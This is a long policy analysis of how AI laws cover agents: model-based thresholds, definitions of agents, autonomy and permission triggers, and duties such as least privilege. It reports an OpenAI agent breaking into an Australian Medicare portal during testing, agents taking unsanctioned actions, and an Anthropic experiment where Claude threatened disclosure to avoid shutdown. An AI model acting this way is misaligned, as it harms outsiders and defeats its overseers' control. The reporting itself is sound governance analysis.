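| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI said it had spent the four weeks between its own discovery and the email "validating and investigating the facts". No Australian AI law set a deadline, and neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 required OpenAI to tell the Australian government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken far too long and had used a public inbox.

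A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. Nearly eight weeks passed before OpenAI noticed the intrusion, and a duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would still have let the company wait until 15 August. The agency had failed to detect the intrusion, and after the email arrived, the government took another nine days to inform its senior officials. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the intrusion.

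The government commissioned a rapid review and set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. No prosecution followed. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an account from the news aggregator HeadTopics, says that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says that the agent broke no current law, but no court or prosecutor has publicly reached that conclusion. In November a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly. The lack of charges is therefore poor evidence that the offence could not have applied.

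On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish the findings. It plans a regulator for AI safety and legislation in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes one recommendation, which is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would no longer have to show that anyone intended the intrusion. The idea comes from general criminal law, since Australia already has an offence of this type for companies that fail to prevent the bribery of foreign officials. For now, the recommendations create no new duty, and the one on incident reporting has no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on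 Cyber Risks* (2026).

### Laws that begin at release

Many product and AI laws take effect when a company sells a product or puts it into service. In the two OpenAI cases, nobody outside the company was using the agent. This raises the question of which laws apply to internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of its own system before or without public release.

| Law | What brings it into play | Does it reach a developer's own tests? |
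|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Careless conduct that causes harm | Yes |
| Computer-misuse offences | Unauthorised access with the required intent or knowledge | Yes, if prosecutors can prove the state of mind |
| GDPR | Use of personal data | Yes, if the test involves such data |
| Contract | An agreement | Only towards people who have an agreement with the developer |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Release on the market or into service | Probably not |
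| EU AI Act | Mostly release on the market or into service | Disputed |
| California's SB 53 | Training a frontier model | Yes, but developers must report only certain incidents |

This comparison strengthens the objection more than its supporters have noticed. Negligence law, which long predates AI, covers an agent that escapes from a test without any argument about definitions. The EU's newest liability directive probably does not, because it gives a complete defence to a developer that never put the agent on the market or into service. If lawmakers replaced general law with a statute tied to release, victims of the next such incident would be worse off.

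People can still sue for negligence only if they know that something happened, and they are less likely to know when a developer uses an agent internally. Customers complain when a product fails, and journalists and regulators hear about it, but when an agent misbehaves in a test, often only the developer's records can explain what happened, and the developer may not have read them. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It has since notified dozens of third parties about unwanted activity by its models. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* adds that Britain's AI Security Institute has documented agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during cyber testing.

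There is reason to treat testing more leniently than sale, because developers need to find out what a model can do before they release it, and a law that punished them for every surprise in a laboratory would discourage them from looking. That argument is persuasive for a test that stays in the laboratory. But the evaluation in the Medicare case was internal only in the sense that no customer had asked for it, since the agent worked on the open internet from the start and sent requests to other people's servers.

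The agent also ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the Australian government faced a less restricted agent than any paying customer would have used. The government had not agreed to take part in the test. A law that applies only once a product is released protects the people who buy or use it, but both victims in these cases were outsiders. The offence that Australia is considering would apply to the company that developed the model, even if the company had not released it. As proposed, the offence would not cover a café chain whose purchasing agent broke into a wholesaler's system.

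## Why have AI rules centred on models?

The focus on models appears mainly in laws on the most advanced AI, and most AI policy documents do not single models out. The official record supports two reasons for this focus: many companies build on the models of a few developers, and those developers can calculate before training a model how much computation the training will use. Timing also mattered in the EU, where lawmakers finished the AI Act before most of today's agents reached the market. Other explanations, such as lobbying or poor public information about agents, are plausible but rest mainly on inference.

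### Where the focus on models appears

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which mapped about 1,000 documents in the AGORA archive, also checked which of ten technical terms each document mentions. Its *AI System Technical Scope* reports that "AI systems" and "AI models" both get broad coverage. "Generative AI", "predictive AI" and "task-specific AI" get less but still substantial coverage, and frontier AI (the most advanced models) gets little. The initiative concludes that the documents generally do not target specific kinds of AI.

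According to a third-party summary of the April 2026 mapping by CSET and the initiative, the documents also cover deployment, operation and monitoring more than data collection and processing. AI policy as a whole therefore does not focus mainly on how companies train models.

These findings concern the words documents use, which may not match the duties they impose. A bill could mention AI systems in its definitions but regulate only the companies that train models. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Technical Scope* gives the same warnings about American documents and overcounting that apply to the risk counts, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact order of the terms.

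The EU's rules on models with systemic risk, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all use training computation to identify the models they cover. Gardhouse and colleagues call the EU's approach "artifact-centric" because its strictest duties depend on a system's intended use or a model's capabilities. Neither reflects what an agent can access. If a café chain gives its purchasing agent access to a second bank account, the possible loss grows, but the legal duties stay the same because the model and the agent's intended purpose have not changed.

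The heaviest duties in the California and New York laws depend on both the developer and its models. The $500 million revenue test concerns the developer, but neither law treats a company as a frontier developer unless it trains a model above the computation threshold. Gardhouse and colleagues put the two laws in a separate group because their heaviest duties depend on characteristics of the developer, a reason that is only partly right.

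### Laws that came before the products

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models later in the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024. The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) lists 67 agents that were available at the end of 2024. The earliest dated from 2023, and about half came out in the second half of 2024, after the text of the Act was final.

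*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that the word "model" was reasonable when lawmakers drafted the Act but has since become a problem, because systems and agents may replace models as significant sources of risk. The dates support the claim that the word was reasonable at the time. They do not show that lawmakers overlooked agents, because the Act's criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk include its autonomy and its access to tools.

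Timing explains much less in the United States. California and New York passed their laws in 2025, when companies were already selling agents, yet both states chose to regulate the developers of large models. California's law, SB 53, even describes a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

A preference for technology-neutral wording may explain why the EU has no separate category for agents. In Recital 12 of the Act, part of the official explanation that precedes its articles, the drafters wrote that the definition of an AI system should give legal certainty while leaving room for rapid technical change. But this preference does not explain why the Act has a chapter on models, because "general-purpose AI model" is a fairly specific technical category. If lawmakers had cared only about neutral wording, they could have used "AI system" throughout.

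### A few developers and many deployers

Regulators who want to make agents safer have far fewer companies to deal with if they focus on models, because only a handful train the leading models while a very large number build and use agents. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini. A single improvement by one of those developers could reach many competing products and thousands of businesses that are unfamiliar with AI law.

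Recital 101 of the Act gives a similar reason. It says providers of general-purpose models have a particular role and responsibility because many other systems may depend on their models. It uses this to justify requiring providers to share information with the companies that build on those models.

Limited resources may have given regulators another reason to focus on a small group of developers. Gardhouse and colleagues report that senior technical staff at the EU's AI Office earn a base salary of $52,000 to $109,000, while METR offers research engineers and similar staff $200,000 to $340,000. METR has about 30 employees and tests almost exclusively for risks from agents built on frontier models. An office that struggles to hire enough people to examine a few models could not realistically inspect every purchasing agent in Europe. However, these figures reflect the AI Office's current capacity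 and don't explain why lawmakers chose to focus on models several years ago.

### Tests that developers already ran

Developers of advanced models had their own testing policies before legislators required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says that every policy it studied in August 2024 used capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Companies committed to testing whether a model was close to being able to help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Some policies also covered models that could replicate on their own or automate AI research. If a model approached a threshold, the company would protect it better against theft and restrict its release.

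SB 53 later required large developers to publish similar frameworks, and the EU's Code of Practice called for signatories to assess many of the same dangers. This timing suggests, but does not prove, that lawmakers adopted a method companies had already tried.

Tests of models can also cover agents. For example, a model can replicate autonomously only if it has tools, so testers have to supply them. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that some risks arise only when a company combines a model with particular tools and settings. A developer can measure how often its model obeys instructions hidden in an invoice, but it does not know whether a café chain using the model has put a spending limit on its agent's account.

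A related explanation is that lawmakers focus on risks that their existing institutions can handle. Franklin scored 21 prominent instruments and found that they gave the most coverage to risks their writers could already address with tools such as safety evaluations, disclosure and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The federal counts by Hung and colleagues fit this pattern, since security and robustness receive far more attention than multi-agent risk.

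But the same pattern would appear if lawmakers thought security was more urgent. Franklin's sample also includes the safety policies of several AI companies, and the people who write those policies often test models too. This explanation is conjecture without evidence from the drafting of particular laws.

### Poor public information about agents

Lawmakers cannot easily write rules for products they know little about. Casper and colleagues found that developers shared plenty of information about what their agents could do, publishing documentation for 47 of the 67 agents and code for 33. But the developers published a safety policy for only 13 agents and results of internal safety tests for five, and reported safety tests by outsiders for six. When Casper and colleagues asked each developer for corrections, 36% replied.

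The 2025 edition covered fewer agents in more detail, with 45 items of information about each instead of 33. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the 30 agents in that edition had formal, published safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself. The two editions do not show a trend, because their selection rules differed and the first included 18 academic projects.

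A lack of published information also does not prove that a company takes no precautions. The AI Agent Index website says only one of the five agents from Chinese companies had a documented safety framework, but notes that some companies may follow safety standards without saying so publicly. Regulators can demand information that researchers cannot obtain.

The index is good evidence that the public knows little about agents' safety, but weak evidence that this ignorance caused lawmakers to focus on models. The focus on models could instead be part of why the public knows so little about agents. The AI Act and SB 53 already make large developers document their models or safety practices, but the small firm that makes the cafés' agent has no comparable duty, so it has less reason to write such documents. More disclosure might therefore result from new rules for agents, rather than being needed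 before lawmakers can write them.

### Political pressure

Companies and governments have openly resisted new AI duties. *State of AI Governance, 2025* (Goswami, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes an open letter in which more than 40 large European companies asked the EU to pause or delay the AI Act's strictest requirements. The letter and the later delay are matters of record. In the paper's assessment, every major power put innovation ahead of accountability in 2025.

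Pressure of this kind can explain why few governments have added duties for agents, but not why the surviving rules concern models, since model rules have faced it too. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models, so its law now focuses even more on models, at least for now. Lobbying may have contributed to the delay, along with late technical standards, but it would be conjecture to say that anyone intended to leave model providers as the main group with duties.

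In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on large models that many technology companies had opposed. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, and warned that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same computation threshold but lighter duties. This suggests that the threshold survived despite his objection because it was practical and kept the number of regulated companies small, although he did not give these reasons in his veto message.

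### The case for counting training computation

By 2024, computation thresholds were the most popular way to decide which advanced models a rule should cover, according to *From Principles to Rules* (2024). Their main attraction is that a developer can work out in advance whether it will cross one. For an ordinary language model, a common approximation is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The six consists of roughly two operations per parameter to predict each token and four to work out how to correct the parameters. If a developer plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the total is

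$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}.$$

That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the 10²⁶ that California and New York use. The developer knows this figure before it has a model to test, so a regulator can learn of the model early. Under the AI Act, providers must notify the AI Office when they expect a model in training to cross the threshold.

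Training computation is also a reasonable first indication of what a model might be able to do, because more of it has generally produced more capable models. Recital 111 of the AI Act describes it as one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities. Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold leaves out most universities and small firms. They also need thousands of specialised chips, so an auditor can check a company's figures against its equipment and electricity use. According to ITU, people also see computation as a useful point of control because a few countries and companies have most of the access to the best chips.

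Supporters treat computation as a rough guide to danger. *From Principles to Rules* describes the threshold as an initial filter that determines which developers must carry out extensive risk assessments. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, the assessment should show that it is harmless, and the developer will have lost some time and money.

A regulator could instead test capabilities directly, as the AI Act allows. But someone first has to decide which models to test, how to test them and what result is serious enough. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* predicts that the threshold will matter more in practice than its status as a mere presumption suggests, because it gives a definite cutoff.

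### Why training computation says less about agents

The main weakness of the threshold is that an agent can become far more capable or dangerous without more training, most clearly when it is given tools. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic gave its Claude model access to a simulated company's emails and a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. Claude read that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to disclose personal information from other emails unless they cancelled the plan. Without access to the emails, the same model, trained with the same amount of computation, would have had neither the information nor a reason to make the threat.

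The software around the model and its settings also matter. The AI Agent Index website rates agents' autonomy from 1 to 5, with less human involvement at higher levels. It found that business agents ran at level 1 or 2 during design but at levels 3 to 5 once deployed. The small firm and the café chain could together make that change by removing an approval step, and the model's developer might never find out.

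The threshold also excludes computation at the time of use, because it counts only training. A model with 400 billion parameters needs roughly 800 billion operations to process each token, so a 500-token answer would take about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations. An agent that processed 10 million tokens while comparing suppliers, checking its work and trying again would need 20,000 times as many. Even that is less than a millionth of the computation used to train the model.

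Extra computation of this kind can greatly affect results. Gardhouse and colleagues cite March 2026 research by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that AI systems succeeded at more cyber tasks when testers let them use more computation. The ITU notes that most computation already goes to running models rather than training them.

Training computation is also an imperfect guide to what the model itself can do. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that smaller models can match larger ones in narrow and sometimes risky areas, and presents experiments on how dataset size affects capability. A firm could train a small model on examples of successful fraud and stay far below any threshold. The paper proposes paying more attention to data. That would help with specialised models but not with tools, because a dataset doesn't show which bank accounts an agent can use.

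Gardhouse and colleagues warn that laws confined to large developers may miss highly capable agents from smaller companies. Most such agents run on a large developer's model, and that developer still has duties, but nobody examines the agent's harness, permissions and spending limits. Companies that make the tools an agent uses can also fall outside the AI Act's main categories, because they provide neither the model nor the AI system. The Act relies mostly on contracts to make them share information with providers of high-risk systems.

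The Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* describes an article that uses the term "governance misspecification" for rules that stop serving their purpose. The article discusses computation thresholds as an example of a proxy, a measurable substitute for what lawmakers care about. If lawmakers care about how much harm an AI system could do, training computation was a closer substitute when most people used models through a chat window than it is for agents with passwords and payment accounts.

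Thresholds remain in use despite these weaknesses. Goswami and colleagues had predicted with high confidence that thresholds would lose relevance in 2025 as computation at the time of use grew and small models improved. They later judged the prediction partially accurate, because the United States had revoked its threshold and the EU's AI Act also contained other criteria. Neither fact supports their reasoning very well, because the revocation was part of a wider political reversal and the EU's other criteria had been in the Act since 2024. Meanwhile, California and New York wrote a threshold into statute.

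### Why rules for models still help

Many of an agent's faults come from the model it is built on, so a rule that makes a model safer can make every agent built on it safer. Gardhouse and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the AI Act, accept that some risks are easiest to reduce in the model, such as repeating sensitive training data or generating prohibited content. If a thousand small firms each had to add their own filters for these, many would do it badly.

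Rules that apply only to the finished product can also leave a fault in the model untouched. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, and OpenAI restored the service after giving users more information about how it handled their data. That information did not remove any personal data the underlying model might already have absorbed. Similarly, if the small firm's purchasing agent obeyed hidden instructions, a regulator could order the firm to withdraw it, but other firms could go on selling agents with the same weakness.

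A threshold based on training computation can also lead to tests that cover more than computation. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a provider whose model crosses the threshold has to test it with tools and surrounding software, so the tests can consider what an agent might do. This is a strong reply to the complaint that a measure of computation leaves out tools, although it does not help with a dangerous model that never crosses the threshold.

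## How could a rule define the agents it covers?

A rule could define the agents it covers by the model they run on, their intended purpose, how independently they work, what they have permission to do, or how many operate together. Permissions are the best guide to the risk of losses such as stolen money and deleted records, because they limit how much an agent can spend or destroy. They are a poor guide to the risk from agents that break out of their limits, so a rule based on permissions would work better alongside rules on the most capable models than as a replacement for them.

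### Why the scope is hard to settle

In agency law, "agent" already means someone with authority to act for another person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the technical term does not require legal personality or legal authority. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) surveyed eleven texts, from the EU AI Act to a bank's press release, and found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI.

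Autonomy, which nearly everyone treats as essential to an agent, is a matter of degree. The purchasing agent may order milk by itself but ask a manager about a new supplier. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that the field has no standard way to classify or measure autonomy.

A user can also create an agent after the sale. If a café manager connects a question-answering chat assistant to the chain's email and payment account, the model and the provider's description of the product stay the same, but the assistant can now spend money. According to *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, published by the trade publication PPC Land, Spain's data protection authority has warned about employees who use no-code tools to build such workflows outside their employer's controls, a practice it calls "BYOAgentic". A rule that applied only to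 products that were already agents when sold would not cover these workflows.

### What existing definitions have in common

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, defines an AI system much as the EU does. In February 2026 it published *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a paper on how others define agents. PPC Land reports that all 18 sources the paper reviewed mention objectives and outputs (for agents, outputs are usually actions), and most mention autonomy. Many, but not all, mention influence on the environment and the ability to adapt, and only four mention the data an agent takes in.

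This agreement is of limited use to a lawmaker. Chatbots also have objectives and outputs, so only autonomy and influence on the environment could distinguish agents from them, and both come in degrees.

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* also distinguishes "AI agents" from "agentic AI". It describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that divide a task and pursue complex goals over longer periods. By these definitions, the purchasing agent is an AI agent but not agentic AI. A law that used only the second term would not cover it until the small firm added another agent, perhaps to check invoices. New Zealand's guidance, by contrast, calls a single system agentic.

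Osmond and Jego object that the number of agents is a poor measure of the danger, since one model that can write to a live database may do more damage than several that only exchange messages. They make the same point about how advanced a model is, because an older, smaller model with access to a database can act in ways that a state-of-the-art model that only writes text can't.

In their view, the risk depends on the engineering around the model: its instructions, its permissions, the isolation of the environment it runs in, and the software that turns its text into actions. If a law defines agents as systems that "reason" or "decide", regulators will examine the model's apparent judgement instead of these engineering choices. The law could then cover harmless software that fits the description and miss systems that were carelessly given access.

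That argument works well for the purchasing agent, since an auditor can check a payment limit far more easily than a model's judgement. But Osmond and Jego treat both instructions and permissions as strict limits on an agent, even though a prompt injection can make a model ignore its instructions. They also say that a system with a fixed model has not changed when it stores new information, but that information might change the agent's next order. Their proposed definition includes planning and "minimal human intervention", so it keeps some of the vocabulary they criticise.

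Osmond and Jego also assessed Singapore's general AI framework from 2020, not its January 2026 framework for agents. The newer framework, which *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes, acknowledges that agents have no agreed definition and describes them as planning and acting over several steps towards a user's goal. It also tells companies to limit agents' tools and permissions, which is much of what Osmond and Jego want.

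Their most useful distinction is between a model and an agent. They argue that a model becomes an agent when software puts it in a loop with tools, and that this is a change in kind, not a higher "level" of autonomy. This works as a test of whether something is an agent at all, but it does not distinguish an agent that waits for approval of every order from one that never asks for approval. A regulator would probably want to distinguish them.

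### The model and its purpose

A rule based on the model would apply before release and would depend on either training computation, which developers can calculate in advance, or tests of what the model can do. A firm that builds agents could avoid a computation threshold by giving more tools to a model below it. Capability tests would make that harder, but the testers would have to guess which tools customers will connect.

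To apply a rule based on intended purpose, a regulator would read the provider's instructions, contracts and sales materials, normally before the agent goes on sale. A provider could avoid the rule by selling a general assistant and letting customers discover the regulated use themselves, though the European Commission's draft guidelines would restrict this.

Nannini and colleagues argue that which EU rules apply to an agent depends on the domain it works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. A test based on an agent's purpose covers the domain and the people affected reasonably well, but it covers the actions poorly, because two agents sold to handle purchasing can have very different powers.

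### How much the agent does alone

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue for a rule based on autonomy. They say that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. Such a rule needs a scale of autonomy, and several exist. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt a six-level scale from driving automation. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role.

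| Level | User's role | What it could look like at the cafés |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The manager decides what to buy and asks the agent to look up prices |
| 2 | Collaborator | The manager and the agent draw up the order together, and the manager can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans the week's orders and asks the manager about preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent orders by itself and asks only when it is stuck or the order is large |
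| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the manager can only read the log or switch it off |

The OECD paper describes four levels of autonomy for an action: the system may only recommend it, take it if a person approves, take it unless a person stops it, or take it with no human involvement. The purchasing agent is at the fourth level for small orders and the second for large ones. A rule based on these levels would have to specify whether it classifies an agent by its most autonomous action or its most dangerous one.

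*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) proposes inspecting an agent's code to measure its autonomy. Feng and colleagues accept this as an easy first check, but say it misses how the agent and its user interact. They suggest giving the agent a set of tasks with no help, then adding more human involvement in each round until it passes. Suppose the pass mark is 95 correct orders out of 100. If the agent gets 70 right alone and 96 when a manager can approve or reject its choices, it is at level 4.

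This test partly measures competence. A careless agent that never asks for help could fail the first round and receive a lower level than a competent agent, even though it would spend money just as freely in a real café.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. A change to any of these would invalidate the certificate. This suits agents better than a single check before release, but a firm that added a tool every month could need twelve renewals a year, even with the faster process that Feng and colleagues suggest for minor updates.

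The easiest way to avoid an autonomy rule is to add an approval button that people press without thinking. Feng and colleagues note that an agent that needs only a simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs none. Their definition of a "user" also includes other AI agents. If a law copied that definition, a firm could have a second agent approve the first one's orders and claim a lower level of autonomy without involving any person.

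### What the agent can do and undo

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, pair the five levels of autonomy with five levels of agency, by which they mean what a system can perceive and affect. At the lowest level, the agent works only on text that someone gives it. The next three levels add, in turn, internal tools, read-only access to outside sources, and the ability to make changes that are easy to reverse, such as drafts. The highest level adds actions that are hard to undo, including payments and final submissions.

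Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. A manager's approval may prevent a payment to a fraudster, but if the payment is made anyway, the approval doesn't make the money easier to recover. Autonomy alone is therefore a poor measure of risk. An agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries on an internal page can run unsupervised with little danger. They see the highest barriers to an agent that carries out a whole procurement process by itself and writes to official records at every step.

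Under a permissions rule, a regulator would look at the agent's credentials, tools and spending limits, and at how much time and money it would take to reverse what the agent does. The rule would apply when someone connects the agent and again whenever its access changes, so it would cover the café manager's chat assistant as soon as the assistant could make payments. No regulator could watch every café, but payment services and software suppliers could keep records of the access they grant.

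The rule would also need a minimum amount, because a $5 payment is at the top of Safin and Balta's scale along with a $5 million one. *The Emergence of Agentic AI*, a forecast from the intergovernmental Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), predicts that transactions run by agents will become mainstream by 2030, with agents placing low-risk orders under spending limits. Without a minimum, the rule would soon cover much ordinary business.

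A firm could try to avoid the rule by splitting one $20,000 payment into forty payments of $500, dividing the permissions among several agents, or labeling a payment "pending" when it becomes final an hour later. To prevent this, the rule could use the combined amount that a business's agents can spend in a day, and count an action as reversible only if someone has a realistic chance to reverse it.

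A permissions test would leave some gaps. An agent with read-only access to the web can still leak data, because its requests to websites can carry confidential information. More seriously, an agent may be able to obtain more access than its operator allowed. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal was supposed to be looking up information, so a permissions test might have rated it as fairly harmless. Tests of the model's hacking ability could have given some warning.

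### How many agents there are

A rule based on scale or interaction would depend on the number of copies of an agent, the total they can spend, and their dealings with other companies' agents. The regulator would have to keep measuring these after release, since an agent with one customer in January may have a thousand by December.

Nobody can currently do this well. Gardhouse and colleagues say that no single participant can get the information needed about interacting agents. They suggest that the EU's AI Office or another central body pool what companies already report. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the economists Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, who observe that the infrastructure to identify and register agents is missing.

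A firm could easily avoid such a rule by spreading copies of its agent among subsidiaries or arguing that a thousand simultaneous sessions are one agent. It could also say that it did not know the other party was an agent, which would often be true because most agents don't identify themselves.

Australia's three tiers, which separate one company's own agents from those of strangers, would be a better starting point for a definition than the OECD's term "agentic AI". The OECD's term wouldn't solve the problem because it describes agents that someone has coordinated, and a café's agent and a stranger's sales agent may have opposing goals and no coordinator.

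### The purchasing agent under five rules

Suppose the purchasing agent runs on a leading model and has one customer, the café chain. It can spend up to $500 a day with approved wholesalers, must ask a manager before spending more, and cannot delete records. The wholesalers' clerks are human. The table applies one possible rule of each kind to this agent. The first rule uses the EU's computation threshold, and the limits in the other rules are invented for illustration.

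| Trigger | Possible rule | Does it apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Training used more than 10²⁵ operations | Yes | The developer's model is above the threshold |
| Intended purpose | The provider sells it for a listed use, such as recruitment | No | Buying supplies is not a listed use |
| Autonomy | Level 4 or 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale | Yes | The agent asks only about large orders |
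| Permissions | Without approval, it can spend over $10,000 a day or permanently delete business records | No | It can spend $500 and delete nothing |
| Scale or interaction | More than 500 copies are in use, or it makes contracts with other companies' agents | No | There is one copy, and it deals with people |

The next table changes one fact at a time and returns the others to where they started.

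| Change | Model | Purpose | Autonomy | Permissions | Scale or interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The daily limit rises to $20,000 | No change | No change | No change | Now applies | No change |
| The agent can delete the chain's accounts | No change | No change | No change | Now applies | No change |
| A thousand businesses each run a copy | No change | No change | No change | No change | Now applies |
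| The wholesalers start using sales agents | No change | No change | No change | No change | Now applies |

The higher limit increases the most the agent can lose in a day fortyfold. Its autonomy stays at level 4 because a manager must still approve anything above the limit. The autonomy rule already applied to the agent, but the regulator can't tell from the autonomy level that the agent has become more dangerous.

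An agent's permission to delete accounts matters even though no money moves. The chain could restore deleted accounts if it kept a backup that the agent could not reach, and the permissions rule would then no longer need to apply. That would give the chain a reason to keep a backup.

A thousand copies could together spend $500,000 a day, and a shared weakness might lead all of them to pay the same false invoice. Each copy remains far below the $10,000 limit, and no café can see the total, though the small firm that sells the agent probably can. In the last case, the wholesalers' decision to automate their sales brings the agent under the interaction rule, although the agent itself has not changed and the café chain may not know that the rule now applies.

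All four changes concern access or numbers, so they favour the last two triggers. If a manager instead asked the agent to rank job applicants, that might trigger the purpose rule but would not trigger the permissions rule. If the small firm switched to a model below the threshold, the model rule would stop applying, even though the agent could spend as much as before.

Lawmakers would still have to choose among the five triggers even if they combined them. A law that applied when any one was met would cover even the most modest version of the purchasing agent, while a law that required all five would cover almost nothing.

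### Is a special category worth having?

The objection that any definition of an agent will soon be out of date is most serious for definitions based on design, such as a language model running in a loop, because developers may build the next generation differently. A definition based on effects should last longer. The term "electronic agent" in the American model statute of 1999 still works because it describes what a program does without human review.

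That definition lasts partly because it is so broad. It could cover a program that sends the same milk order every Monday. Such breadth is harmless in a statute about whether contracts are valid, but would be excessive in one that imposed expensive duties. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says traditional software typically follows a fixed route, while an agent may generate different ways to reach a goal. A rule could use this distinction to narrow the definition, covering only systems that choose their own steps and also have permission to do something risky.

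The Monday order would then be exempt, but so would the faulty program behind Knight Capital's trading losses. Since fixed software can also be dangerous, the better reason to exempt it is that other law already covers it. In Knight Capital's case, that law was a rule for brokers.

Small developers could find any of this burdensome. California's SB 53 protects them by reserving its heaviest duties for large companies, but a faulty agent made by a ten-person firm can still cost a wholesaler $20,000. A minimum based on permissions would be fairer. A small firm could stay outside the rule by keeping its agent's daily limit low, which would reduce the risk the rule is meant to address.

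Lawmakers could also add provisions on agents to existing law instead of creating a special category. *Regulating AI Agents*, by Gardhouse and colleagues, concludes that frameworks such as the AI Act already apply to agents in principle, and that the main difficulty is how well their rules fit agents. Osmond and Jego want governments to revise existing frameworks with engineers' help. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests that the UK government may need to modify the common law or extend existing regulators' powers to cover agents' actions, for example by making developers or deployers responsible.

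This approach avoids much of the argument over how to define "agent". A financial regulator could write rules for software that makes payments, and a data protection regulator could do the same for software that opens personal files. The weakness is that new provisions cover only what the existing category covers. If the EU added detailed rules on agents to its high-risk category, they wouldn't apply to a purchasing agent with a $20,000 daily limit, because purchasing is not on the high-risk list.

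A new category is therefore most justified where an agent can take costly, irreversible actions and no regulator supervises that work, as in ordinary business purchasing. Banking and recruitment already have regulators and legal categories, so adding a permissions test to current rules would probably achieve more there than a new definition.

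## What duties would fit agents, and who would carry them?

Most proposals would require companies to limit an agent's permissions, record its actions, monitor it while it works and keep a way to stop it. The agent's builder and deployer would carry most of these duties because they choose its tools and accounts. Large AI and cloud companies already offer several of these controls, but there is little public evidence of how much harm they prevent. The controls do least to address failures that arise when agents from different firms interact.

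### Ten principles from Singapore

In May 2026 Singapore brought together AI developers, academics, government safety institutes and civil society groups to agree on priorities for safety research. The result, the 2026 Singapore Consensus, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and is not a policy document. Its companion report on agents comes closer to a list of duties. It sets out ten principles:

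- Least privilege: an agent has only the access its current task needs.
- Traceable identity: others can establish which agent acted, and for whom.
- Auditability: authorised people can reconstruct what the agent did.
- Validated deployment: release depends on tests that suit the agent's autonomy and setting.
- Adversarial resilience: the agent can withstand attacks and recover from them.
- Multi-agent stability: failures do not build up or spread as agents interact.
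- Runtime assurance: the agent still behaves as it did when someone approved it.
- Interruptibility: people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse it.
- Legibility: people can understand why it acted.
- Human oversight: people make the decisions at set points, depending on the stakes.

The companion report finds that practice is most settled where a principle, such as least privilege, comes from ordinary security engineering. Testing has fewer established methods, and the stability of multi-agent systems is still a research subject. Much of the evidence comes from companies' own descriptions of their products, so it shows more reliably that a control exists than that it works. The ten principles also don't cover an agent that works exactly as its engineers intended but pursues the wrong goal effectively.

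Reid and colleagues note that researchers often disagree about how to describe failures and measure their frequency, even when only one agent is involved. In 2025, IAPS described work on remedies as being in its infancy. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, has published a research agenda with 45 detailed questions about governing agents. One of its three main subjects is how to evaluate the remedies.

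### Permissions and testing

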